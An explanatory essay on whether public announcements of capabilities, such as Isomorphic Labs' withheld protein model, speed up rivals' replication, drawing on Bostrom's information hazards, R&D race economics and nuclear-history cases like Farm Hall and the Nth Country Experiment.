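# Existence Proofs and Capability Announcements as Accelerants of Replication

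## What the claim says and what an announcement can reveal

Isomorphic Labs (2026), a London drug-discovery company owned by Alphabet, announced on 10 February that its new protein model had more than doubled the accuracy of its predecessor, AlphaFold 3, on the hardest part of a public test. The company published scores and a few successful predictions but withheld the method. Researchers who build open versions of such models now had good reason to think the result was attainable, but they had to guess how to achieve it.

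An existence proof here is credible evidence that somebody has achieved a capability, whether or not they reveal the method. In AI it usually takes the form of a capability announcement, a public statement of what a system can do. The system is often a withheld model, which its developer describes without releasing the weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which are needed to run it). Sometimes the developer also withholds the method or all access. The claim is that such announcements accelerate replication, meaning that rivals reach roughly the same capability sooner than they otherwise would, by the same method or a different one, even though nobody has told them how.

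Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. A credible announcement raises rivals' belief that the goal is reachable.
2. It also raises their wish to reach it.
3. Stronger belief and a stronger wish each bring replication forward.
4. So withholding the details protects a developer's lead less than it seems to.

These steps can fail separately. The first works only on a rival that has doubts, since a laboratory that was already 95 per cent sure has little left to learn. The second can happen without any doubt. When Gabriele Corso, who co-developed the open model Boltz-2, called the Isomorphic result "a new baseline to match" in Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*, he was describing a target, and he said in the same interview that his own team was already seeing gains. The third step depends on what is holding the rival back, since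 being convinced does not give a laboratory a dataset it lacks.

The conclusion compares the dates on which a rival would succeed under three choices by the developer. Let S be the date if the developer stayed silent, A the date if it announced without details, and F the date if it published everything. A developer that announces but withholds the details delays the rival by A − F. If it believes the delay is S − F, it overestimates by S − A, which is the acceleration caused by the announcement. With invented figures of five years, three years and one year, the developer counts on four years of protection and gets two. The claim is hard to test because only one of the three dates ever occurs. A rival that succeeds three years after an announcement may have been going to do so anyway through parallel progress, in which case S equals A and the announcement did not speed it up.

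### Bostrom's hazards

Much of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011). By an information hazard he means a risk that comes from spreading true information, or from the chance that it will spread, where the information may do harm or enable someone to do it. False information is outside the definition. Bostrom then sorts the hazards by what passes from one party to the other:

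- A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon.
- An idea hazard comes from a general idea, "even without a data-rich detailed specification".
- An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to potent ideas or data, even when they are already "known".

His first example of an idea hazard is the thought of using a fission reaction to make a bomb, which he writes may be "all the guidance a suitably prepared developer requires". He adds that merely demonstrating that something is possible, such as a nuclear bomb, is sometimes valuable information and can make it more likely that someone else will try to replicate the achievement and succeed. Convergence Analysis' *What are information hazards?*, an explainer on the paper, says that showing one has done a thing communicates the true idea that it can be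 done.

An attention hazard arises because an adversary looking for ways to do harm faces a huge number of them, most of them poor. Singling out the potent ones shortens the search, even if every fact involved was already public. Bostrom adds that further discussion of a public idea, or a clumsy attempt to suppress it, can draw more attention to it. In the argument above, the idea hazard relates mainly to the first premise and the attention hazard mainly to the second, though an announcement may well create both.

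Bostrom describes a mechanism but doesn't show that any of this happens often. He says his aim is to catalogue ways in which information can cause harm, and he declines to estimate how common or serious the harms are or how they compare with the benefits of information. He says those questions need an answer before anyone can reach a considered view on policy. He hedges the sentence about the bomb with "sometimes" and "can", and in that passage he names no country that profited in this way.

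He does apply the mechanism to military research, where he comes close to the fourth step of the argument. He suggests that a country may be unable to keep secret more than about one generation of weapons beyond its enemy's level. If so, introducing new generations faster would not widen its lead and would only speed up both sides' progress. A country already superior in conventional arms might therefore harm itself by rushing to build a fission bomb long before its enemies could have built one. This conjecture covers every kind of leak, including stolen blueprints, so it only loosely supports a claim about bare announcements.

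Whether announcements speed up replication is a separate question from whether faster replication is bad. Convergence Analysis points out that information can carry a risk of harm and still be worth sharing on balance. This matters for scientific models, which often everybody except the developer wants to see replicated. Bostrom's list of hazards includes the risk that a competitor grows stronger by obtaining information. A drug company that loses its lead this way has been harmed, but patients may have gained. Even the developer can have mixed views. Isomorphic's president, Max Jaderberg, told Scientific American that he hoped the company's report would "galvanize" other teams.

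### Feasibility and route

Bostrom's idea hazard covers two kinds of knowledge. Feasibility information is the knowledge that at least one route to a goal works. Route information is the knowledge of which routes work or fail. For example, the fact that a nuclear bomb has exploded is feasibility information. The fact that its makers used fission is coarse route information, and the blueprint is detailed route information.

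A small example shows how differently the two behave. Suppose a rival has ten candidate approaches, thinks it an even bet that one of them works, thinks that no more than one does, and has no favourite. Each approach then has a 5 per cent chance. Now someone else announces success. If the rival is sure that the winning approach is on its list, each chance doubles to 10 per cent. The project as a whole looks far better, and the rival has no better idea of where to begin. (If the winner may have used something off the list, the ten rise by less.)

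Suppose instead that the rival hears of no success but learns that seven of its ten approaches fail. The search is now much shorter, but the chance that some approach on the list works has fallen from 50 per cent to about 23, and a cautious manager might close the project. If the rival also hears of a success, each of the three remaining approaches has a one in three chance of working. Feasibility information gives a rival reason to keep searching, and route information narrows the search, so each is more useful to a rival that already has the other.

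### Protein models from AlphaFold 2 onward

Most of the recent evidence on withheld models comes from protein structure prediction. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and its function depends on that shape. The sequence of amino acids is easy to read, but finding the shape by experiment can take months or years, according to Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models*. Scientists had therefore tried for half a century to compute the shape from the sequence.

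The breakthrough in protein structure prediction was AlphaFold 2, from the Google subsidiary DeepMind. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that the system's predictions had a median backbone error of 0.96 ångström in the 2020 blind assessment, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångström wide. AlphaFold 2 was built for single protein chains, and it compares the target with related sequences from other organisms, looking for positions that have evolved together.

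Drugs work by binding to proteins, however, so a drug designer needs the shape of the two together. In co-folding, one model predicts a single joint structure for several molecules and estimates its own confidence, which users treat as a sign of whether the molecules really interact (*FoldKit* (2026), a paper on software for storing such predictions, explains the practice plainly). AlphaFold 3, which Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs built together, brought co-folding to nearly every type of molecule in the public archive of solved structures. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) describes the main design change, which was to replace AlphaFold 2's specific rules for placing amino acids with diffusion, a technique that starts from atoms in random positions and removes the noise step by step. Because AlphaFold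 3 works on bare atoms, it can treat a drug, a metal ion or a strand of DNA in the same way as a protein.

The open successors include OpenFold, which the Columbia biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi co-founded to rebuild AlphaFold in public, and the Boltz, Chai and Protenix models, which Buntz (2026) lists beside it in *Boltz built its drug-discovery API ‘for agents as much as for people’*. Another is ESMFold2, which the research organisation Biohub (2026) released in May. It also predicts complexes, and it builds on a language model trained on about 2.8 billion protein sequences. Isomorphic's IsoDDE, from February 2026, is closed. An open rival followed in July, described in the OpenDDE Project's *Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine* (2026). The abstract claims accuracy at IsoDDE's level, but the body of the paper describes a remaining gap.

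### Steps of disclosure

Between silence and full release there are at least seven steps, and the AlphaFold line has examples of most of them.

| Step | Feasibility information | Route information |
|---|---|---|
| Rumour | Weak | None, unless the rumour names an approach |
| Bare claim | As good as the developer's credibility | Next to none |
| Benchmark scores | Strong if the test is blind or independent | A little |
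| Sample outputs | Strong if outsiders choose the cases | A little, more in bulk |
| Restricted access | Very strong within the limits of the access | Some |
| Method | No better than the results published with it, until someone rebuilds the system | Most of it |
| Weights | Complete | Partial |

Anyone can start a rumour without risk, so it should shift a rival's beliefs very little, though it can shift attention a good deal. A bare claim has a name attached and a reputation at stake, and its force depends on who makes it. Isomorphic had helped to build AlphaFold 3, so its claim to have gone well beyond AlphaFold 3 needed less support than the same claim from an unknown firm. A rival learns little about the route from either a rumour or a bare claim, beyond the reasonable guess that a developer has built on its own earlier work.

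Scores give a rival a more precise idea of how well the system performs, on which tasks, and compared with which competitors. How much the rival should believe them depends on who had the test answers. The assessment that AlphaFold 2 won uses newly solved structures that have not been made public, which rules out an entrant that has simply seen them before, and it ran a year before Jumper and colleagues published their method. Scores that a developer computes for itself on a public test are weaker evidence, but they can still hint at the method. AlQuraishi, looking at how well IsoDDE did on molecules unlike any in its training data, told Scientific American that "they must've done something pretty novel". If he is right, a rival can infer that existing methods will not be enough. Isomorphic Labs also published a chart of antibody accuracy against the computing spent on each prediction, showing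 that extra sampling improves accuracy. Rivals could already have known this, because Abramson and colleagues had picked their best antibody predictions from a thousand runs of the model.

Sample outputs let outsiders compare the system's work with experimental results, though a handful chosen by the developer shows the system at its best. If the developer releases outputs in bulk, a rival can also train on them. The OpenDDE Project, for example, included predictions from the public AlphaFold database in its training data.

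Restricted access lets rivals query the system themselves, and the pattern of successes and failures can suggest how it works. How much they can learn depends on the restrictions. AlphaFold 3 appeared in May 2024 with a free web server for non-commercial use. In a letter to *Nature*, which had published the paper, critics complained that the server allowed ten predictions a day and refused new drug-like molecules. They argued that predictions for such molecules were among the paper's central claims and that nobody could test them. Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024) quotes the letter at length.

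The same release shows that a developer need not follow the steps in order. *Addendum* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) notes that the original article included extensive pseudocode, a description of the program that is precise enough to guide a programmer but that a computer can't run. The code for running the model followed six months later. DeepMind had thus disclosed much of the method before it released the means of checking the result. According to ASBMB's *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source*, the letter called this level of disclosure "appropriate for an announcement on a company website". That was a fair complaint for scientists who wanted to verify or use the model, but pseudocode is far more useful than an announcement to a rival with programmers and computers.

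Releasing a model's weights settles whether the capability is feasible, because anyone who has them can run the model. A rival that only wants to use the capability no longer needs to replicate it. But the weights don't reveal most of how the developers made the model. DeepMind released AlphaFold 2's weights and described its architecture, but kept the training code and some of the training data, including alignments of related sequences that took a lot of computing to produce. According to Understanding AI, many groups therefore adjusted the finished model and never trained their own. OpenFold set out to train one, and used four million hours of donated computing to recreate the alignments.

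## How knowing that something works changes a rival's decisions

The mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote in *Communication, Secrecy, and Social Policy*, a chapter of *The Human Use of Human Beings*, that a scientist who attacks a problem he knows to have an answer is already "some fifty per cent of his way toward that answer". He drew the idea from codebreaking, where the most important thing to know is that the message isn't gibberish. Senders sometimes mix in meaningless characters for this reason, to mislead an opponent. Wiener thought of nature as a code too, and of the atomic bomb as proof that one passage of it made sense. He called the possibility of the bomb "the one secret concerning the atomic bomb which might have been kept". Once it was out, he expected others anywhere in the world to need only a few years to build one, because able scientists and suitable laboratories were so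 widespread.

The passage appears in the revised edition, which Wiener wrote after the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, so he was explaining an event rather than predicting it. He gives no calculation for the fifty per cent. A small model shows when such a figure is reasonable and when it is far too high.

### Whether to start

Suppose a laboratory believes with probability p that a goal is reachable with means like its own. If the goal is reachable, each year's work succeeds with probability h = 0.3; otherwise, it never succeeds. A year's work costs 10 and success is worth 100. All the numbers in this model are illustrative. The expected return on a year's work is then p × h × 100, or 30p. The work is worth starting only if this exceeds 10, which requires p to be above one third.

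A laboratory that thinks the goal is reachable with probability p = 0.2 expects a year's work costing 10 to return 6, so it never starts. If a competitor's credible announcement of success raises p close to 1, the expected return rises to nearly 30, and the laboratory starts. It has learned nothing about the method, so its yearly chance of success, if the goal is reachable, is still 0.3, and it will need a little over three years on average.

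### Whether to keep going

Belief also decides when a laboratory gives up. A failed year counts as evidence against the project, because failure is certain if the goal is out of reach and only 70 per cent likely if it isn't. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the new belief p′:

p′ = p(1 − h) / (1 − ph)

The numerator is the chance that the goal is reachable but the year fails anyway, and the denominator is the total chance that the year fails. A laboratory that starts at p = 0.5 falls to 0.35/0.85, or 0.41, after one failed year and to 0.33 after two, just below the threshold of one third, so it quits. It only needs to look one year ahead, because further failure would only lower p, so a year that isn't worth paying for now won't be worth paying for later.

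If the goal was reachable, the laboratory had a 51 per cent chance of success in those two years and a 49 per cent chance of abandoning something that works. A laboratory that knows the goal is reachable keeps going after a failed year because it has no reason to doubt that it can succeed. Its chance of success is also 51 per cent after two years, but rises to 83 per cent after five and 97 per cent after ten. Ignoring interest, the unsure laboratory can tell its funder to expect a net gain of about 7 from the whole venture, while the certain one can tell its funder to expect about 67.

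The table below gives the same calculation for other starting beliefs. The last column shows the gain from an announcement that the laboratory fully believes and that leaves the prize at 100.

| Belief before the announcement | Failed years before quitting | Chance of success before quitting, if the goal is reachable | Gain from the announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Never starts | 0% | 100 points |
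| 0.5 | 2 | 51% | 49 points |
| 0.8 | 6 | 88% | 12 points |
| 0.95 | 11 | 98% | 2 points |

Wiener's fifty per cent roughly matches the row for even odds only by coincidence, because he was describing distance to the answer and the table gives the chance of ever finding it. The value of knowing that an answer exists depends almost entirely on how much the scientist doubted it, so no single percentage can be right. His other remark, that the scientist's "entire attitude is changed", fits the model better. After a failed year, a team that knows the goal is possible will look for its own mistake instead of concluding, as a team in doubt would, that the goal may be impossible.

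In the model, a laboratory can only work or stop, but a real one can also work harder. Hussain's *A R&D Race with Dual Uncertainties* analyses a race in which firms choose their effort continuously. It finds that a firm's research intensity equals the intensity it would choose if it were sure the project was feasible, multiplied by its current belief that it is. By that rule, news that raised belief from 0.5 to 1 would double the effort, and news that raised it from 0.95 to 1 would add about 5 per cent. Applying the rule to news of a rival's success extends Hussain's result, because in his race the first firm to succeed takes the whole prize and no one is left to respond.

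### Which route to try

So far the laboratory has repeated attempts that each have the same chance of success. Suppose instead that exactly one of eight equally likely routes works, and that each takes six months to test. On average, the laboratory finds the working route after 4.5 tests, or 2.25 years. News of a success alone doesn't shorten this search. A hint that leaves only two candidates cuts the average to 1.5 tests, or 0.75 years.

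A hint that narrows the search can also make it worthwhile for a laboratory that doubts the goal is reachable. If each test still costs 5 and the prize is still 100, but the laboratory is unsure whether any of the eight routes works, it breaks even on searching the list when it puts the probability that one works at about 0.34. If it learns that the working route, if there is one, must be one of two, the break-even probability falls to about 0.10. A laboratory that puts the probability at 0.2 would not search the list of eight but would test the two, even though the hint has not made it more confident that the goal is reachable.

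Failure has a different effect here, because each failed route also narrows the search. For a laboratory that began at even odds, the chance that the next test succeeds rises from one in sixteen at the start to one in nine at the last route, so once it has begun, it has no reason to stop before the end of the list. Such a laboratory may begin because it learns that the result is feasible, but it doesn't need that information to continue. Most real projects probably mix the two kinds of search, since a team can rarely be sure whether a route doesn't work or the team just carried it out badly.

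Wiener describes a delay during the war caused by missing route information. A type of integral equation that he had helped to solve came up in his own work and in at least two unrelated military projects, but secrecy kept the solution from passing between them, so three groups in effect had to make the same discovery. He estimated the delay at six months to a year, and probably considerably more.

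Competing firms have little reason to tell each other about failed research. *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition* (Akcigit and Liu, 2013) models two firms that start on a risky line of research and can switch to a safer, less lucrative one. A firm must patent or publish a success to profit from it, so successes are public, while dead ends stay private. When one firm hits a dead end and quietly switches, its competitor may go on paying for work that can't succeed. A firm that has found nothing and has seen no patent from its rival can also become discouraged and leave a line that would have worked. A rival's silence is therefore weak evidence that the problem is hard. An announcement of success would remove that discouragement, but the firm still wouldn't know which lines its rival had tried and dropped.

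Moscarini and Squintani (2007) reach a related conclusion with a model in which each firm has private evidence about how quickly the invention is likely to come. The pessimistic firms leave the race too early, so secrecy slows innovation.

### When the effect shrinks or reverses

An announcement does little for a confident laboratory, so the people most likely to change course are those who never started or who have given up. They may not be the developer's main competitors, as the developer sees them.

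A laboratory may also doubt the announcement. At p = 0.2, the odds that the goal is reachable are one to four, and the laboratory needs odds better than one to two to start. It will start only if it thinks the developer is more than twice as likely to make such a claim when the goal is reachable as when it isn't. If it thinks the claim is three times as likely, p rises to 0.43, which is enough to begin work, but the laboratory quits again after two failed years. Wiener's codebreakers face the same problem when they know that the enemy sends decoys, because a message in the right format no longer proves that there is anything to read.

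Hussain's main example, cold fusion, followed roughly this course. In 1989 two scientists at the University of Utah, Stanley Pons and Martin Fleischmann, announced that they had apparently produced energy by fusion at room temperature. They had run a single experiment and hadn't verified it, because they had heard rumours that an Italian team was close. Many groups rushed to reproduce the result, most failed, and research tapered off to a low but steady level. Since most groups couldn't obtain the result, hardly any can have been close to it beforehand, so progress already under way is unlikely to explain the rush. The case shows that an announcement can quickly set many people to work, but not that it helps them succeed sooner, since most of them failed.

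Being second may also be worth much less than being first. At p = 0.95, a year's work is worthwhile only if success is worth more than 10/(0.95 × 0.3), or about 35. Below that, the laboratory stays out even though it is nearly sure of the science. An announcement can raise the laboratory's belief while reducing the value of success. If belief rises to 1, the expected return on a year's work increases only if the fraction of the original value left for the runner-up is larger than the laboratory's earlier belief.

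Suppose half the prize is left. The sceptic, who had put the probability that the thing works at 0.2, now expects a return of 15 instead of 6 and starts work. The believer, who had put it at 0.95, expects 15 instead of 28.5 but carries on. If only 30 is left, a year of work has an expected return of 9 and costs 10, so the sceptic stays out and the believer stops. The announcement has then ended a project that would very probably have succeeded.

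How much a runner-up can still gain depends on what the first developer does with its success. A broad patent might leave almost nothing, while a withheld model can leave a good deal, because people who can't use it still want an equivalent. The teams building open protein models may have lost very little when Isomorphic announced IsoDDE, since Isomorphic kept the model to itself and wasn't competing to supply one. A drug company hoping to reach the same targets first has more reason to be discouraged.

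### Research races under uncertain feasibility

Economists studied how falling behind discourages a rival well before they studied what the rival might learn from the leader. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983) showed in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that even a tiny lead can make a follower drop out if the follower has no way to leapfrog the leader. A race with several stages can allow leapfrogging and so sustain competition. Models of this period generally assumed that the invention was feasible, so the leader's progress showed a follower only that it had fallen further behind.

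Choi (1991), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty*, dropped that assumption. In Choi's model, firms don't know the hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that research succeeds (h above), but they can see when a rival reaches an intermediate stage. When a rival gets there first, a firm's chance of winning falls, but the firm may also learn that the project is easier than it had feared. Choi phrases this second effect as "If you can do that, why not me?" Hussain's summary, that the follower speeds up where earlier models had it slow down or quit, describes the case in which this encouragement outweighs the lower chance of winning.

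Choi also assumes that a firm that leaves the race can't return. This excludes a laboratory that gave up years ago and comes back when it hears of a success, a possibility Choi himself mentions. He adds that firms facing an unknown hazard rate might each prefer the others to go first. In that case, the prospect of a rival's existence proof slows early work. He also offers his model as a possible explanation of shelving, where a firm withholds an innovation it has already made. Presumably such a firm doesn't want to show its rivals what is possible.

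*Dynamic R&D Competition with Learning* (Malueg and Tsutsui 1997) models a one-stage race in which the hazard rate is unknown and firms keep adjusting their spending. As time passes without success, the firms grow more pessimistic, cut their spending and may leave. Belief falls as it does in the small model, but here the firms also respond to one another. With more competitors, each firm tends to work harder at any given belief, but beliefs also change at a different rate, so the paper can't establish in general whether a more crowded race has higher spending at a given date. In the small model, for example, two laboratories that both start at 0.5 and see each other fail drop to 0.33 after one year instead of two, and both quit. Malueg and Tsutsui's race has no intermediate success for a follower to observe, so it supports the claim that doubt makes firms give up but doesn't show what they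 do when somebody removes the doubt.

Dosis and Muthoo (2019), in *Experimentation in Dynamic R&D Competition*, combine the two sides in a model where firms can leave and return freely. Two firms must each complete a research stage and then a development stage, and the first to finish both wins the whole prize. Neither knows at first whether the project is viable. Each sees what the other does and finds, and revises its beliefs by the same formula as above. When one firm completes the research stage, both learn that the project is viable, but the other firm is now a stage behind and stays in only if the prize is large enough.

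With a yearly cost of 10 and a success chance of 0.3 at each stage, their formula gives a prize of about 134 as the minimum needed to keep the laggard in the race. At a prize of 100, the laggard drops out even though it no longer doubts feasibility. The small model gave a much lower threshold because it required only one success and fixed the runner-up's reward in advance. Here the laggard needs two successes and gets nothing if the leader finishes first.

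The same threshold affects the leader. Just below a prize of 134, the laggard drops out and the leader expects to gain about 101. Just above it, the laggard stays and the leader's expected gain falls to about 79. Dosis and Muthoo infer that a leader has a strong incentive to reveal an early breakthrough when this will drive the rival out, and would prefer to hide it when the rival would stay. They suggest this as a possible extension and don't prove it, since firms in their model can't conceal anything. If they are right, developers will be more likely to announce a success when they expect the news to discourage rivals, so it would be risky to judge the effect of all successes from the announced ones. Scientists also announce results for credit, and companies to raise money, so discouragement is at most one motive among several.

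A follower that works harder after a competitor's success may be doing so either because it is now more confident that the goal is feasible or simply because it is behind. In Doraszelski (2003), *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, the firms' growing stocks of knowledge affect their behaviour, and under some conditions the firm that is behind works to catch up.

Dosis and Muthoo's own example doesn't isolate the effect of knowing that something works. In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller announced that they had found superconductivity, the loss of all electrical resistance, in a ceramic at 35 kelvin, a temperature that physicists had thought impossible. The next year another group presented materials that worked at around 90 kelvin, and after a conference in New York hundreds of scientists "went on a work rampage", according to an account that Dosis and Muthoo quote. The physicists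 had learned that high-temperature superconductors were feasible, but they had also learned to look among ceramics, which is route information. The rush alone can't show how much each kind of information contributed to it.

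## What physicists worked out once they knew the bomb existed

By the time Wiener wrote of the "one secret" that might have been kept, American scientists had been making the same argument for years. It isn't clear who made it first, but Thorfin Hogness published it about three months after Hiroshima. Hogness was a chemist who had directed a division of the Metallurgical Laboratory, the Chicago branch of the wartime bomb project. In an article that University of Chicago Magazine has republished, he wrote that the greatest of the atomic secrets "has already been divulged—the bomb is successful". He thought every power on earth now knew that it could and must make a bomb.

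Hogness also describes a proposal to keep this secret. Before Hiroshima, some scientists on the project argued against using the bomb at all, even in a demonstration, because other countries might assume the project had failed and not try to build one themselves. Their opponents replied that the secret would get out anyway. They also raised three objections unrelated to what a rival would learn: somebody had to account for two billion dollars, further funding needed public support, and holding the bomb back might lead to many American deaths. Hogness thought the proposal impractical.

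People who thought the secret was out disagreed about what was left to protect. Hogness thought that other countries still lacked know-how and industrial capacity. Wiener mocked the "touching belief" that only Americans had know-how. In 1949, after the Soviet test, Time's *Science* column went further, saying there had never been an atomic secret because physicists had known for ten years that uranium atoms split and release energy. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the bomb, also thought its basic idea involved no secrets, according to the Federation of American Scientists, though he believed the hydrogen bomb did have one worth protecting.

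Time's version is exaggerated. Knowing that an atom splits doesn't mean knowing that a government can turn the effect into a weapon during a war. Shapin (2021) points out in *Loose Talk*, a review of Alex Wellerstein's history of nuclear secrecy, that many scientists on both sides thought this impossible or too expensive.

That history, *Restricted Data*, opens with the White House press release of 6 August 1945. Until that morning, even American interest in such a weapon had been Top Secret. According to Shapin, Hiroshima revealed that such a bomb was possible, that the United States had made one, and that others with the same knowledge and resources could make one too. Shapin reports that Wellerstein, looking back on the decades of secrecy that followed, thinks sensitive information has mattered less to the spread of nuclear weapons than treaties, diplomacy and export controls on hard-to-make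 components. Wellerstein also thinks that ending all the secrecy tomorrow would not make the world measurably more dangerous.

This supports the saying's claim that the remaining secrets are worth little, but it doesn't show that the first secret was worth much. If information counts for less than factories and treaties, knowing that a bomb works may also count for less, unless that knowledge leads governments to build the factories.

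### Farm Hall

The British were secretly recording ten German nuclear physicists when the physicists learned of the bomb. The Allies had brought them to Farm Hall, a country house in England, in July 1945 and held them there for six months. The group included Werner Heisenberg, the leading figure in German nuclear research, Otto Hahn, one of the discoverers of fission, and Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker. The transcripts were declassified in 1992, according to Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall*.

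On the evening of 6 August, a British officer told Hahn that the BBC had announced an atomic bomb, and Hahn told the others at dinner. German History in Documents and Images' *Transcript of Surreptitiously Taped Conversations among German Nuclear Physicists at Farm Hall* records their conversation. Heisenberg didn't believe the news, and Weizsäcker didn't think it had anything to do with uranium. According to their captors, the men suspected a bluff to make Japan surrender until the official announcement at nine o'clock convinced them.

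Few of them had doubted the basic physics. Heisenberg said that night that in the spring of 1942 they had convinced a minister with "absolutely definite proof that it could be done". But they had doubted that anybody could do it soon. Hahn had expected it to take another twenty years, and Weizsäcker said they had all been convinced that nobody could finish a bomb during the war. They had also known for years that Americans were interested. Weizsäcker remembered a letter from 1940 in which an acquaintance mentioned separating isotopes with General Electric. (Isotopes are forms of an element that differ in weight, and a uranium bomb needs the rare isotope uranium-235.) Knowing that a rival was trying had not persuaded them that it would succeed. So they learned from the news that a large enough effort could finish a bomb within the war, which is a narrower lesson than the saying suggests.

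The difficulty of building a uranium bomb depended on how much uranium-235 it needed, because separating the isotope is laborious. Hahn asked Heisenberg whether 30 kilograms would be enough, and Heisenberg thought not. Hahn then asked why he used to talk of 50 kilograms and now talked of two tons. Heisenberg said it might be 50 kilograms, or 500, or 5,000, and that they didn't even know the order of magnitude. Yet on 14 August, eight days after Hiroshima, he gave a lecture at Farm Hall that set out a workable theory of a nuclear explosive.

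By then he knew much more than that the Allies had succeeded. At dinner on the first evening the men already had a figure for the cost, and Heisenberg remarked that if the Allies had spent all £500 million on separating isotopes, it was possible. After the nine o'clock broadcast he was talking about a workforce of 180,000. The men at once began to guess how the Americans had separated the uranium. Their guesses included diffusion and huge numbers of mass spectrographs, which sort atoms by weight. Both were close to methods that Time later listed as the American ones. The men spent most of the next morning reading newspapers.

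Figures of this kind can expose a mistake in a calculation. Paul Harteck, another of the internees, guessed that a mass spectrograph might produce a milligram of uranium-235 a day and that the Americans could have used a hundred thousand of them, which would make 100 grams a day. At that rate 50 kilograms would take about 16 months and two tons about 55 years. An American success in 1945 was therefore strong evidence against the larger figure, and it gave anyone who had calculated two tons a reason to check his work. Whether Heisenberg reasoned this way is a guess, but knowing that something has worked could help a physicist in this way even if he knows nothing about the method.

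The news could also mislead. Weizsäcker read in a newspaper that the Allies were unable to control the energy, and concluded that they had no working reactor. He expected historians to record that the Americans and English had made a bomb while the Germans made a working reactor. In fact, the Allies had been running a reactor since 1942, and the Germans had never got theirs to work.

A government order or a bigger budget can't explain Heisenberg's improvement, since the internees had no programme, no laboratory and no state to work for. Other motives may have played a part. Walther Gerlach, who had run the German project at the end of the war, was heard sobbing in his bedroom, and he admitted to Hahn that he was upset because the Americans had done better. Heisenberg hoped to work with the British and Americans. He also had free time and a problem that everyone around him wanted to discuss.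 The recordings therefore make it possible to study the news apart from the money that usually follows it, but not to tell whether Heisenberg improved because he believed more strongly that a bomb was possible or because he gave the problem more attention.

The size of the improvement also depends on how much Heisenberg knew before, which historians and physicists dispute. Bethe (2000), in *The German Uranium Project*, argues from the recordings that Heisenberg did not know in 1945 how to calculate the critical mass, the smallest amount of material that can sustain a chain reaction. Bethe infers that he had not worked on bombs during the war. If that is right, Heisenberg went from not knowing how to do the calculation to a workable theory in eight days. McCauley (2024) argues that Heisenberg already had a usable formula from his reactor work but had misinterpreted it. In that case, the news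 may have led him to correct something he had written years before. In Klaus Gottstein's more sympathetic account, Heisenberg had refrained from calculating a precise figure, perhaps more from lack of will than lack of ability, and was relieved that the impracticality of the project spared him a moral decision.

The wartime record doesn't settle the matter. In *A Lecture on Bomb Physics*, given in February 1942, Heisenberg told senior officials that pure uranium-235 would be an explosive of unimaginable force. The historian David Cassidy, who introduces the published translation, judges the talk accurate in all essentials as far as it goes, apart from a mistake about reactors. But on how much uranium-235 a bomb would need, Heisenberg said only "a certain amount". His own recollections don't help much either. On the evening of 6 August he said that about a year earlier, when asked whether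 the Americans might drop a uranium bomb on Dresden, he had answered no "with complete conviction". The next day he said that in July 1944 he had told an SS official that an American bomb was absolutely possible.

McCauley's reading seems the most likely of the three, because it explains both the speed of the correction and Hahn's memory of a much lower figure. It also makes Farm Hall a weaker example of guidance than it first appears. Heisenberg was about as well prepared as anyone outside the Allied project could be, which fits Bostrom's remark that the bare idea may be enough for "a suitably prepared developer". If McCauley is right, the news helped Heisenberg see what was wrong with an answer he already had, but that doesn't show it would have helped a physicist starting from nothing.

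### The Nth Country Experiment

In 1964 the Livermore laboratory in California, which designs American nuclear weapons, asked young physicists to do deliberately something like what Heisenberg had done in captivity. The project tested whether a small country could design a weapon without access to secrets, according to the National Security Archive (2025), a Washington research institute that has published the declassified records. Behind the project was the question of which country would get the bomb next. Analysts called it the "fourth country" until France became the fourth in 1960, and the "Nth country" after that.

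The laboratory began the experiment with two physicists who had recently finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They were to produce a credible design for a weapon with a militarily significant yield, using only unclassified publications, the laboratory's computers and unclassified technical help. A supervising committee communicated with them only in writing, so that its members' facial expressions could not reveal that the physicists were on the right track.

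The work took three years instead of the one Livermore had planned. The physicists worked part-time and put in about three person-years in total. They also chose the harder of two problems, partly because it was more interesting, and said they could have finished the easier one much sooner. In April 1967 they were ready for a "hypothetical test", in which the laboratory's experts assessed the design on paper without anyone building it.

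Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, concludes that there is no evidence the bomb design was a success, although many people have cited the experiment as proof that three beginners can design a nuclear weapon from library books. He points out that censors have removed the parts of the summary report that would show whether the design would have worked. According to the surviving parts of the expert critique, Livermore's own calculations disagreed with the physicists' predictions, and the critics thought the designers' confidence in the expected yield was unwarranted. Wellerstein's hunch is that the design would have yielded a few kilotons at most.

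The main evidence on the other side was Dobson's recollection, decades later, that James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the report, had told the physicists their device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. Records that the National Security Archive published in 2025 show that Frank told officials at the time that the experiment had been a success, and that the State Department called the design workable in a notice of a briefing. These statements show that the laboratory's verdict was favourable, and Wellerstein did not discuss them in 2012. But Frank was describing a project he had helped to run, and the calculations behind the verdict are still secret. The design would probably have exploded, though it is much harder to say how powerfully.

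Even a clear success would be weak evidence about the effect of existence proofs. The physicists compared themselves with the wartime scientists at Los Alamos, who had more people, more experience and stronger motives. For their part, they wrote, they had "the advantages of knowing that a bomb could be built" and of a large technical literature published since 1945. They also had better computers. The experiment can't show how much each advantage helped, because nobody attempted the same task without some of them. By 1964 nobody could have recruited physicists who didn't know about the bomb. Some of the literature also existed only because the bomb had worked and governments had then published about it or paid for further research.

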